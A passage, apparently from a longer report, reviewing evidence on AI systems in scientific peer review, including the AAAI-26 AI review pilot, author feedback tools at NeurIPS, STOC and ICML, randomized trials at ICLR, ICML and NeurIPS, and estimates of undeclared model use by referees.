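King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after an AI review than after a human one, or whether AI reviews would help editors make better decisions. They say more evidence is needed to extend the results beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. They disclose that they helped create and run rapidPeer, though a finding that models outperform its referees does little to promote the service.

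They nevertheless suggest how journals could use AI reviews, and Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, summarizes one version:

1. The journal publishes an official prompt for reviewing papers.
2. Authors run it on their manuscript and revise until they are satisfied.
3. They submit the paper with the final AI review and a letter explaining any remaining disagreements with it.
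4. The editor compares this with a second AI review, generated with a prompt that the journal keeps private.
5. The editor calls in human referees for difficult cases and makes the decision.

The private prompt matters because authors who revise against a public one could satisfy it without improving the paper. It is only a partial safeguard, since a second prompt given to the same model is likely to miss many of the same problems.

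The early steps in using models as reviewers need no new policy. Turner reports that Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting. NEJM AI has gone further. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, its editor-in-chief has announced decisions within seven days, based on the opinions of an associate editor and two models. A human expert still compares their own opinion with those of the models.

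The main objection is that someone must be accountable for the decision. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Peer Review in the Era of AI* (2025) argues that peer review is about judgment and accountability, and that nobody can hold an AI system responsible for a mistake. Turner accepts that AI reviews may be better at helping authors improve a paper, but thinks an accountable person must decide whether a sound paper is important enough to publish, because this is a judgment about what a field should read.

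King and Worthington's proposal already leaves the decision to an editor, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the editor also needs human referees. Accountability is a weak reason to keep them, because most referees are anonymous and face no consequences for a bad review. A better reason is that editors often handle papers outside their own specialty. An editor who can't tell whether an AI review is right can't defend the decision, and would still need to ask someone who knows the subject.

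King and Worthington also worry that if most journals relied on AI reviews, research could become narrower and a few companies could gain a great deal of influence over what gets published. Comparing pairs of reviews can't detect either effect, because both would appear only across thousands of papers.

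## The AAAI-26 pilot and AI feedback for authors

In the autumn of 2025, the AAAI conference added AI reviews to its live review process, where they could affect decisions. All 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received an AI review. In October 2026, King and Worthington still called this the largest deployment to date. Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, published a description of it and a survey of the people involved in April 2026. Other conferences have been more cautious and given AI feedback only to authors, before submission.

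### Who read the AI reviews, and when

AAAI received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and its committee nearly tripled to over 28,000 people. The conference reviewed main-track papers in two phases. In Phase 1, each paper had at least two human reviews and the AI review. Senior committee members, who rank between referees and area chairs, then recommended which papers should continue. Papers that continued got additional referees in Phase 2, and their authors could write a rebuttal only in that phase.

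Leaving scores and recommendations out of the AI reviews seems to have been a sensible precaution. In an experiment described in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), Verma's team had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language-processing conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. GPT-5, the model behind the AAAI reviews, accepted about two-thirds of the manuscripts, and four of the older models accepted nearly all of them. The prompts didn't mention a target acceptance rate, which probably made the models more lenient.

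According to AAAI's instructions for referees, senior committee members and area chairs could read the AI review as soon as it was available. Referees saw it only when the paper was rejected in Phase 1 or reached the rebuttal stage, so they wrote their own reviews without its influence. They could then revise their reviews and ratings. Because senior committee members and area chairs had early access, the AI review could contribute to a paper's rejection in Phase 1, when the authors had no chance to point out a mistake in it.

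### From PDF to finished review

The system first resampled each paper's images to a fixed resolution, so that large figures wouldn't exceed the reviewing model's input limit. A text-recognition model called olmOCR then converted the PDF to plain text, with equations in LaTeX and tables in a regular layout. The reviewing model received both the PDF and the text, with advice on when to rely on each, because it had misread mathematical notation and tables in early tests with the PDF alone.

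GPT-5 then went through the five stages described earlier and could run code both when assessing the experiments and when checking correctness. For the literature search, it was prompted to use only published work from leading venues, not preprints. This kept unreviewed claims out of the reviews but may also have made it miss recent competing work, since machine-learning papers often circulate as preprints for months before publication.

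After the five stages, GPT-5 drafted the review, critiqued its own draft and revised it. Biswas and colleagues ran the first 30% of papers through the five stages and inspected the results by hand before processing the rest.

Once all the reviews were finished, a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, checked them for offensive or biased language, missing parts and anything that revealed an author's identity. It also looked for signs of ethical problems or rule-breaking in the papers. People then read every flagged review and found several papers that broke the anonymity rules and a few with possible ethical problems, such as software license violations.

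This check couldn't show whether the criticisms were right, because o4-mini never saw the papers. When it announced the pilot, AAAI (2025) promised that human experts would review all model-generated content. For most papers, the first person to read the finished AI review was probably the senior committee member who had to use it.

Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 randomly chosen AI reviews and found only one error, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue.

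The system produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper, or less than $23,000 in total. OpenAI donated the credits and agreed not to log the papers. Biswas and colleagues have not published the exact prompts, because authors could use them to tailor papers to the system. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the prompts prevents other researchers from reproducing the reviews.

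### What participants thought of the reviews

AAAI invited authors and committee members to fill in a questionnaire about each review they could see, whether human or AI. It received 5,834 responses:

| Respondents | About AI reviews | About human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Referees | 1,305 | 879 |
| Senior committee members | 117 | 433 |
| Area chairs | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 2,009 | 3,825 |

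Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria and worse on the other three. The five largest advantages and all three disadvantages were:

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews (points) |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
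| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents thought the AI reviews caught more errors than the human reviews but also made more. A reviewer that makes more specific technical claims could easily do both.

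These overall differences are hard to interpret because different mixes of people rated the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, even though neither group preferred either kind. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing the two kinds of review separately among authors and among committee members. The differences were consistently larger among authors.

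In questions about the AI reviews alone, 53.9% of respondents found them useful and 20.2% did not, while 61.5% expected AI reviews to be useful in future peer review. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human referee would probably have caught. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that the AI review raised important points that the human reviews had left out, and 37.6% disagreed.

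Respondents also left 320 usable written comments, which GPT-5.4 sorted into themes. The most common complaint about the pilot was that the AI reviews assessed novelty, significance and impact poorly. Respondents also often complained that the reviews dwelt on minor issues, were too long, misread papers, and showed a shallow understanding of the research area. One respondent who was otherwise impressed said the review tended toward exhaustive checklists and didn't judge which issues mattered most. The most common praise was that the reviews turned criticisms into concrete suggestions for revision.

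Biswas and colleagues think the excessive length is easy to fix by limiting the output, but setting priorities is harder. The two problems are connected, because a model that can't tell major points from minor ones may cut the wrong ones when it has to write less.

### Why the effect on decisions is unknown

Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% said that the AI review changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it did not. If the 13.8% rate held across all papers in the pilot, it would amount to about 3,200 papers. But the figure is a poor guide to how the AI reviews affected decisions, because more than 90% of the responses came from referees, who had already written their own reviews. The senior committee members and area chairs, who could read the AI review before making Phase 1 decisions, contributed only 129 responses.

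The timing of the survey is also a problem. For papers rejected in Phase 1, referees received the questionnaire with the decision, too late for a change of mind to affect the outcome. For the remaining papers, referees received it at the start of the rebuttal period, so those who answered promptly couldn't report how the AI review affected the later discussion.

The larger problem is that every paper had an AI review, so there was no comparison group. AAAI could have withheld the AI review from a random sample of papers, then checked whether senior committee members were more likely to reject papers with an AI review than papers without one that had the same human scores. If so, the model might have found serious errors, or its long lists of minor complaints might have made good papers look weak. Experts would have had to read some of those papers to find out which. The planted-error tests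 show that the system catches many more errors than a single prompt does, but they don't show how committee members use its findings.

The survey is weak evidence even about the quality of the reviews. Responding was voluntary, and the 2,009 responses about AI reviews cover at most 9% of those reviews. People with strong opinions about AI in peer review may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also knew which review the model wrote, so some may have rated the idea of AI reviewing more than the review itself.

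Unlike the AI reviews, the human reviews also came with scores. In the NeurIPS 2022 experiment described earlier, authors gave much lower ratings to reviews that recommended rejecting their papers. AAAI authors may similarly have marked down human reviews for low scores, but they couldn't mark down AI reviews for the same reason. Disappointment doesn't fully explain the ratings, though, because authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected.

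Verma also points out that the pilot's report doesn't cover referees' own use of AI. If some referees had a model write their reviews, part of the comparison was between two AI reviews.

### The NeurIPS 2024 checklist assistant

Feedback that only the authors see carries less risk, since they know the paper well and can ignore a mistaken criticism. NeurIPS tried this in 2024 with a much narrower task. Authors who submit there must complete a 15-question checklist, which covers, for example, whether the paper discusses its limitations and reports error bars. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that took each question separately and gave GPT-4 the paper, the question, and the authors' answer and justification. GPT-4 commented on the answer and marked it as satisfactory or in need of improvement.

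Authors submitted 234 papers to the assistant, including repeat submissions. For every submission, it suggested improving at least 8 of the 15 answers, and for more than half, it suggested improving 12 or more. So many suggestions give authors little help in deciding what to fix. The assistant also asked for details of how one thought experiment was set up, and assumed that a paper on interpretability (explaining how models work) involved human subjects.

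Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful, and about the same share planned to make changes. The share who had expected it to be useful was about 20 percentage points higher. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccurate feedback and 14 were about feedback that was too strict.

Authors mostly revised the checklist. Of the 35 responses that described planned changes, 14 mentioned fuller justifications for checklist answers and only six mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. In 40 cases, authors resubmitted a paper to the assistant, and more than half of the justifications they had changed were at least twice as long as before. Goldberg and colleagues also found that a dishonest author could get a more lenient assessment by having a model rewrite the justifications, including with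 invented content, so a better assessment did not guarantee a better paper.

### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) looks for errors in the research itself. Google first offered it in November 2025, in a version focused on proofs, to authors submitting to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that authors had opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the trial. STOC warned authors on its *Experimental Program* page that the tool lacked knowledge of the field's standard unwritten results and might wrongly flag proofs that relied on them.

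The ICML program that followed was much larger, at about 4,500 papers, and also covered experiments. Jayaram and colleagues report these survey results:

| Answer | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found significant gaps in theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
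| Led to new experiments | not reported | 31% |

The 90.7% helpfulness figure for ICML is doubtful. It would mean that about 665 of 733 respondents found the feedback helpful, but Jayaram and colleagues' retrospective on the program reports 73.3% of 869, or about 637. If the 733 responses are a subset of the 869, the smaller group can't contain more satisfied authors than the whole. The two reports probably counted the answers differently, and 73.3% is the safer figure.

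The last two rows of the table are more informative than the satisfaction ratings because they concern what authors found and did. A gap in theory counted only if it took more than an hour to fix. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, said the tool found a subtle but fatal bug in an algorithm in time to fix it. According to the ICML retrospective, the 35.4% is a share of only those authors whose papers contained theory, and the 31% is a share of only those whose papers contained experiments. Some of the new experiments may have added little.

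The ratings for factual grounding are much less encouraging. About 44% of respondents at STOC and 35% at ICML did not say that the feedback was mostly grounded. Jayaram and colleagues report that the most common problems include feedback that falsely claims a proof is wrong. An author can usually dismiss such a claim quickly, but a senior committee member who didn't write the proof might believe it.

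Jayaram and colleagues also tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer-science papers containing 29 known errors in equations or proofs that had led to corrections or retractions. It found 26 of the errors (89.7%), compared with 16 (55.2%) for a single call to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the errors were real rather than planted, the result is impressive next to the 16% that Teo and colleagues' system achieved on withdrawn papers.

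However, the sample is small, and a 95% confidence interval for the tool's detection rate runs from about 74% to 96%. The retractions may also have been in the model's training data or in the tool's web search results. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that a single model call for each new arXiv paper would have caught more than half of these errors before submission. They don't report how many false alarms came with the correct detections, so we don't know how much work authors would have to do to check them. Authors at STOC and ICML used a version based on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so the test doesn't show how many errors the tool found in their papers.

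None of these programs measured whether the feedback improved papers' reviews or chances of acceptance. Authors chose whether to use the tool and whether to answer the survey, and those who cared most about fixing their papers were probably more likely to do both. ICML received at most one survey response for every five papers. A lottery for access would have allowed a fair comparison, but the organizers wanted as many authors as possible to have the tool.

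### Which venues have adopted AI reviews since

AAAI is continuing its pilot for the 2027 conference, with a system revised in response to the first round. Each paper again gets one AI review without ratings, and referees see it only after submitting their own reviews. Senior committee members also get AI summaries of the referees' discussions. Because every paper in Phase 1 gets an AI review, the 2027 pilot won't have a comparison group either.

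The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026), an ethics notice for the EMNLP test discussed earlier, describes a survey on how useful and accurate the AI reviews are. The survey is meant to inform later practice at EMNLP, AAAI and other AI conferences.

The Paper Assistant Tool has spread faster than official AI reviews. By May 2026 it had reviewed over 10,000 papers across STOC, ICML and NeurIPS, according to Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery*. The NeurIPS version added a more thorough search for related work and an analysis of each paper's strengths and weaknesses. ICLR offered the tool to authors in September 2026. NeurIPS and ICLR both limited it to one run per paper and kept the feedback out of the review process.

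CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, has chosen narrower tools for 2027. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks whether submissions are complete, matches papers with referees, and helps people decide which papers to reject without full review, though people make every decision. Cox and colleagues argue that humans and software fail in different ways. They cite an automated check that found made-up references referees had missed in NeurIPS and ICLR papers.

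## Randomized trials at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS

AAAI couldn't tell how its AI reviews affected decisions, because every paper got one. A randomized trial instead chooses at random which papers or referees get the treatment being tested. With thousands of reviews in each group, the groups are nearly alike in every other respect, including unmeasured ones such as how busy the referees are. If the outcomes then differ by more than luck would explain, the assignment caused the difference.

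This reasoning applies only to the randomly assigned groups. Conscientious referees are probably more likely to act on a model's advice, so comparing referees who took the advice with those who ignored it could make the advice look helpful even if it were useless.

### ICLR 2025: feedback on referees' drafts

For its 2025 conference, ICLR tested a program that commented on referees' newly written reviews. Submissions had grown by 61% in a year, and the quality of reviews was uneven. Zou announced in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* that the program would try to make reviews more constructive and would play no part in decisions. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026.

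Before reviewing began, the organizers randomly divided the papers into three equal sets, in which none, half or all of each paper's reviews would get feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

The program posted its comments on OpenReview about an hour after a referee in the feedback group submitted a review. Only that referee and the program chairs could see the comments. The referee could revise the review or ignore the comments, and authors saw only the review as it stood at the end of the review period.

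The program looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks in reviews. It made five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without showing it the referee's scores. The first two calls independently drafted comments from the paper and the review, to get a wider range of comments. The third merged the two lists. The fourth checked the comments for accuracy and clarity and removed nitpicks that might annoy referees. The fifth paired each remaining comment with the part of the review it was about.

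Other calls to a language model then ran four "reliability tests" to check that the feedback made constructive suggestions, was addressed to the referee, did more than restate the review, and had the right format. If it failed any test, the program started over, and after a second failure it posted nothing. None of the tests checked whether the feedback was right about the paper, so that depended on the fourth call. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

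Of the reviews selected for feedback, 18,946 received it. Of the other 3,521, the program found nothing to improve in 2,692 and failed its own tests on 829. These 3,521 reviews were 15.7% of those selected. Thakkar and colleagues say that less than 8% of the selected reviews went without feedback, but that figure is a share of all the reviews at the conference.

Most of the feedback was about vague comments in the reviews. The program rarely told referees that they had misunderstood something, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage of the paper that proved it. The trial therefore mainly tested the effect of asking referees to be more specific.

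### What the feedback changed

Referees updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the control reviews, not counting typo fixes or changes only to the score. Comparing these rates slightly overstates the effect, because the 26.6% excludes 3,521 reviews that were assigned to feedback but got none, while the control group still includes reviews of the same kind. The rate for the whole feedback group was 22.4% if referees updated none of those 3,521 reviews, and 23.9% if they updated them as often as control reviews. Assignment to feedback therefore raised the update rate by roughly 13 to 15 percentage points, a large effect for optional advice.

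The next table gives average lengths in words. Chance created only the first two columns:

| | Control | Assigned to feedback | Got feedback, didn't update | Got feedback, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review | 7 | 21 | 2 | 80 |
| Authors' rebuttal | 807 | 855 | 840 | 896 |
| Referee's reply to the rebuttal | 110 | 116 | 115 | 129 |

Assignment to feedback made the average review 14 words longer. This tripled the number of words that referees added after first submitting their reviews, which is the 200% increase that Thakkar and colleagues report. Fourteen words would be about 3% of the 454-word average review in the ICLR 2026 sample discussed earlier.

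The larger figure of 80 words covers only referees who chose to update their reviews, so it doesn't measure the effect of the feedback. In both groups, referees who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to update than those who submitted late, so those who update are probably more organized to begin with. Control referees who updated also seem to have added a lot of text. If the control reviews that nobody updated grew by zero to two words on average, the updated ones must have grown by about 55 to 75 words for the overall average to be seven. The feedback may have lengthened reviews mostly by getting more referees to revise, and only a little by making each revision longer.

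Referees who updated their reviews incorporated about two-thirds of the comments they had received, based on a model's comparison of the original and updated reviews. Among all referees who received feedback, the share was about one-sixth.

Thakkar and colleagues asked two AI researchers to compare the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a post on ICLR's blog, Zou and Thakkar report this as feedback improving reviews in 89% of cases. But the 100 reviews all came from referees who had received three or four comments and had taken up more than 60% of them. Referees left about three-quarters of the reviews that received feedback unchanged. The revised versions were probably also longer, which tends to raise ratings even when the added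 text is useless.

Some of the published examples are less encouraging than the ratings. One referee had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of models from Meta. The program pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, which the referee had apparently missed, and the referee changed the question to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The new question is more specific, but it asks for another experiment. Another referee had complained that a paper tested its method only on classification. The program gave two example questions for the authors, and the referee pasted both into the review word for word. The program therefore wrote part of that review, although ICLR had promised that it wouldn't write reviews.

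Authors' rebuttals were 48 words (6%) longer when the review was in the feedback group, and referees' replies were six words longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, perhaps because clearer reviews are easier to answer. They may be right, but longer rebuttals also take more work to write and read.

Oddly, authors also wrote longer rebuttals to reviews that received feedback but didn't change (840 words) than to control reviews (807). Better reviews can't explain the difference, since these reviews were almost the same as before. Referees who left their reviews alone may still have kept the feedback in mind during the discussion, or the difference may be due to chance. Authors who write long rebuttals tend to do so for all their referees, so the 44,831 reviews amount to far fewer independent observations of rebuttal length.

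The feedback had little effect on scores. Before the rebuttal, 8.1% of referees with feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change didn't differ significantly. During the rebuttal period, the shares were 31.7% and 30.6%.

ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none. The difference isn't statistically significant. With about 7,700 papers in the first group and 3,850 in the second, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so the trial rules out a large effect on acceptance but not one of two or three points. Zou and Thakkar consider the lack of a significant difference consistent with the program's purpose, which was to improve discussion and not to argue for or against papers.

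The trial also can't separate the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of getting any feedback, because referees in the control group received none. Some referees might have revised their reviews after an automatic message asking them to reread and be more specific, especially if they knew that the program chairs could see the message. A third group that received such a message would have shown how much the language model itself contributed.

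### ICML 2026: two policies for referees

ICML randomized its rules on referees' use of language models. It had banned their use in 2025, and for 2026 it introduced two policies, which Kim and colleagues studied with the organizers' help. The *conservative* policy banned models at every stage of reviewing. The *permissive* policy let referees use models to help them read the paper and polish the review, but not to judge the paper, suggest points or questions, or draft the review. Referees under this policy could upload the submission if the service didn't train on it and limited how long it kept the data.

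ICML could randomize only some of the policy assignments because it respected authors' and referees' preferences. Authors required the conservative policy for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%) and allowed either policy for the rest. Of the referees ICML asked in advance, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one, and 49.9% accepted either. Each referee followed one policy for all the papers they reviewed.

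In the first randomization, the organizers picked 1,686 papers at random from the 16,877 whose authors allowed either policy, and assigned them only conservative-policy referees. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive policy but could still have conservative-policy referees. At the conference's average of 3.8 reviews per paper, these 15,191 papers would have received about 58,000 reviews. Permissive-policy referees wrote about 34,000 reviews, all of them for these papers. So even if everyone had obeyed the rules, about 40% of the reviews in the permissive group would have come from referees who weren't allowed to use a model.

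The second randomization, of referees, gives a cleaner comparison. Among referees who accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one, the organizers randomly assigned 1,008 to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers that had at least one referee from each group. These referees may not be typical, because people with strong views about AI had mostly ruled themselves out.

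| Outcome | Papers switched to conservative | Papers left permissive | Difference between referees of the same paper (permissive minus conservative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not applicable |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

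The policy made almost no difference to scores, confidence or decisions. The estimate for decisions is the least precise, because only 1,686 papers switched. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rate is about −1.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

Reviews were slightly longer under the permissive policy, by something like two sentences. Kim and colleagues give the increase as 5.5% to 7% in their abstract and 5.5% to 7.7% in their introduction. The averages for papers differ by 250 characters, or 7.4%. The 5.5% presumably comes from the 199-character difference between referees of the same paper.

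Area chairs rated the quality of reviews of permissive papers 0.08 points higher, but adjusting for length cut the gap to 0.04, and the comparison between referees of the same paper showed no gap. These results are compatible, because the second comparison had quality ratings for only 560 papers and its confidence interval (−0.112 to 0.097) includes 0.08. The rating form may also have lowered the permissive group's ratings, since it required area chairs to give the lowest rating to reviews that appeared to be fully AI-generated.

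### What referees reported doing

In July 2026, Kim and colleagues surveyed the people who had reviewed for ICML and received 1,486 valid responses, including 1,311 from referees and 160 from area chairs. Of the 732 referees who said they were under the conservative policy, 22.5% had used a model anyway. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% had used it in at least one way that the policy banned:

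| Use by permissive-policy referees | Share | Status under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | 40.7% | not addressed |
| Brainstorming feedback or questions | 24.2% | banned |
| Expanding notes into full text | 22.8% | not addressed |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | 16.2% | banned |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | 14.8% | banned |

Checking technical correctness was the most common of these uses, and ICML's policy was unclear on whether it was allowed. Referees who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known what was allowed. One said that the model had sometimes influenced their final judgment.

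The true rates of rule-breaking are probably higher. Only about 7% of eligible referees responded, and the survey left out those ICML had already caught breaking the rules, some of whom had lost their own submissions as a penalty. Referees with ICML's top award for good reviewing made up 41% of respondents but 25% of all referees. Reweighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results, but it can't account for referees who broke the rules and preferred not to discuss it, even anonymously.

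Of the referees who used models, about 76% said that a model saved them time, the same share said it improved their reviews, and 57% said it made them more confident in their evaluations. The trial doesn't support the last claim, since referees under its two policies reported the same confidence. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which referees' confidence was unrelated to the quality of their reviews. Neither this trial nor ICLR's measured time spent reviewing, so the evidence that models ease the shortage of referees is still only what referees report. Feedback like ICLR's may add to referees' work, because they are asked to go back to a review they thought they had finished.

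Half of the referees hadn't used a model, and the reason they gave most often was the rules (61.7%). Others distrusted the models' judgment or wanted to reach their own conclusions, and 11.8% thought that peer review should be done by people however good the models become.

ICML gave area chairs no specific rules on using models, and 47% of those who responded had used one for their duties. Apart from polishing text, the most common use was to summarize the referees' different views during the discussion. Models may therefore have influenced area chairs' recommendations in both arms of the trial.

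Of all respondents, 53.9% wanted ICML to try clearly labelled AI reviews like AAAI's, with 31.7% favouring them only for authors who ask and 22.2% for every submission. Another 29.9% were opposed, and the rest were unsure.

### Why a small effect of the policy doesn't mean a small effect of AI

The trial's two policies only partly changed what referees did. Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group of randomized referees through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classified 48.2% of the reviews as human-written under the conservative policy, which banned AI entirely, and 35.4% under the permissive policy. By this measure, more than half of the reviews written under the ban involved AI, and lifting the ban raised that share by only 12.8 percentage points.

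Kim and colleagues correctly argue that the policies changed behavior, so disobedience alone can't explain the lack of an effect. But model use changed by only 12.8 percentage points, which is small enough that a large effect of use on scores could go undetected. If using a model changes a referee's score by E points on average, and the permissive policy raises the share of referees who use one by s, the expected difference between the two groups' average scores is s × E. We can therefore estimate E by dividing the observed difference by s.

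The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing by 0.128 gives a range for E of about −0.5 to 0.55 points. This range is wide, because papers' average scores on the six-point scale have a standard deviation of about 0.7. In the survey, the share of referees who used a model rose from 22.5% to 91.5%. With that figure, s is 0.69 and E lies between about −0.1 and 0.1 points.

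The true value of s is probably between these two. Pangram can't detect a referee who used a model only to understand the paper, so it may miss much of the use that the permissive policy allowed. The survey probably misses people who broke the ban, and its permissive group includes many referees who had asked for that policy and were keen to use a model. Depending on which measure is more accurate, the trial either shows that this kind of AI use hardly affects scores or provides little evidence about its effect.

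Even the narrow range applies only to referees who changed their behavior because of the policy. People worry most about referees who would paste a paper into ChatGPT and submit the result under either policy. Those referees do the same thing in both groups, so any effect on their scores cancels out. The groups differed mainly in whether rule-abiding referees got help with reading and polishing, and it isn't surprising that such help had little effect on their scores.

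The trial is much better evidence about which policy conference organizers should adopt. Under either policy, the papers in the ICML trial would have received nearly the same scores and had a similar acceptance rate. The results therefore give little support to the idea that a ban protects a conference's decisions from AI, or that limited permission noticeably improves them. They don't show what would happen under a ban that organizers could enforce, or under a policy that let models judge papers.

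### NeurIPS 2026: logging what referees ask

The NeurIPS experiment addresses some of these problems by giving referees direct access to the model through an interface built into OpenReview. It randomly assigns one of the three conditions mentioned earlier (no help, open-ended conversation or structured guidance) separately for each paper. The same referee can therefore work under different conditions, so researchers can compare that person's reviews with and without help.

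NeurIPS also records everything referees type into the interface and all of the model's replies, with identities replaced by random codes. Researchers will therefore know whether a referee asked the model to explain a proof or to list weaknesses. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had to rely on a detector and on what referees remembered two months later. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which condition each one came from.

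The comparison will still depend on referees in the first condition working without a model. NeurIPS (2026) prohibits them from sharing submissions with any model it hasn't approved, but ICML's experience suggests that some will do so anyway. Referees may also carry over habits from papers they reviewed with a model's help, such as looking for a type of flaw it had flagged. Both would reduce the measured difference between the conditions. Only referees and authors who consented take part, so the participants may view AI more favorably than most.

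Researchers can't tell from area chairs' ratings whether the model made reviews more accurate, but they could use the logs to find criticisms that came from the model and have specialists check them against the papers. NeurIPS had not published any results by early December 2026.

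## Undeclared use of language models by referees

Outside an experiment, referees who use a language model rarely have a reason to disclose it, especially where the rules forbid it. Researchers have therefore inferred use from the wording of reviews and from surveys. The organizers of ICML 2026 put a trap in the submissions to detect it.

### Counting words across thousands of reviews

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first large estimate of how much review text came from a language model, based on changes in how often adjectives appeared. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, some words that language models favor became much more common in conference reviews. In reviews for ICLR 2024, "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before, and "commendable" about ten times.

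They began with two reference collections, one of ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT and one of reviews that a model had written. For each adjective, they measured how often it appeared in the sentences of each collection. They then treated a new set of reviews as a mixture of the two. Suppose that a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences and 1.9% of the sentences in the new set. If α is the share of AI sentences in that set, then

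1.9 = 1 × (1 − α) + 10 × α

and α is 0.1, or 10%. The real method uses all non-technical adjectives at once and picks the α that makes the observed sentences most probable. On test mixtures of conference reviews with a known share of AI text, it was off by less than 2.4 percentage points.

The estimated share of AI text in reviews ranged from 6.5% of sentences at CoRL 2023, a robotics conference, to 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, with 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023 and 10.6% at ICLR 2024. Reviews for 15 Nature-family journals showed no significant rise. Having ChatGPT correct typos and grammar barely changed the estimate, but a full review that it expanded from a referee's outline counted as AI text. The figures therefore don't show whether referees let a model judge the paper or had it write up their own notes.

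The method also can't tell whether AI wrote a particular review. In the example, people wrote nearly half of the sentences that contain the telltale word (0.9 of every 1.9), and 90% of the AI sentences don't contain it. These errors average out over a whole conference, but a single review has too few such words for that, and some referees wrote "commendable" long before ChatGPT.

Liang and colleagues compared groups of reviews and estimated a higher share of AI text in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, reviews whose writers reported low confidence, and reviews by referees who replied less often to rebuttals. This is consistent with hurried referees turning to models, but doesn't prove that they do.

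### More recent estimates

The best-known recent figure comes from Pangram, the company whose detector Kim and colleagues used at ICML. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), it reported running a new version on all ICLR 2026 reviews. The detector sorts text into five levels, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It labeled 15,899 reviews (21%) fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it labeled none of them fully AI-generated.

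Pangram sells this detector, so it benefits from a striking result, but the reviews are public and other researchers can check them. The 10.6% figure is a share of sentences and the 21% figure from two years later is a share of whole reviews, so together they don't show that use doubled.

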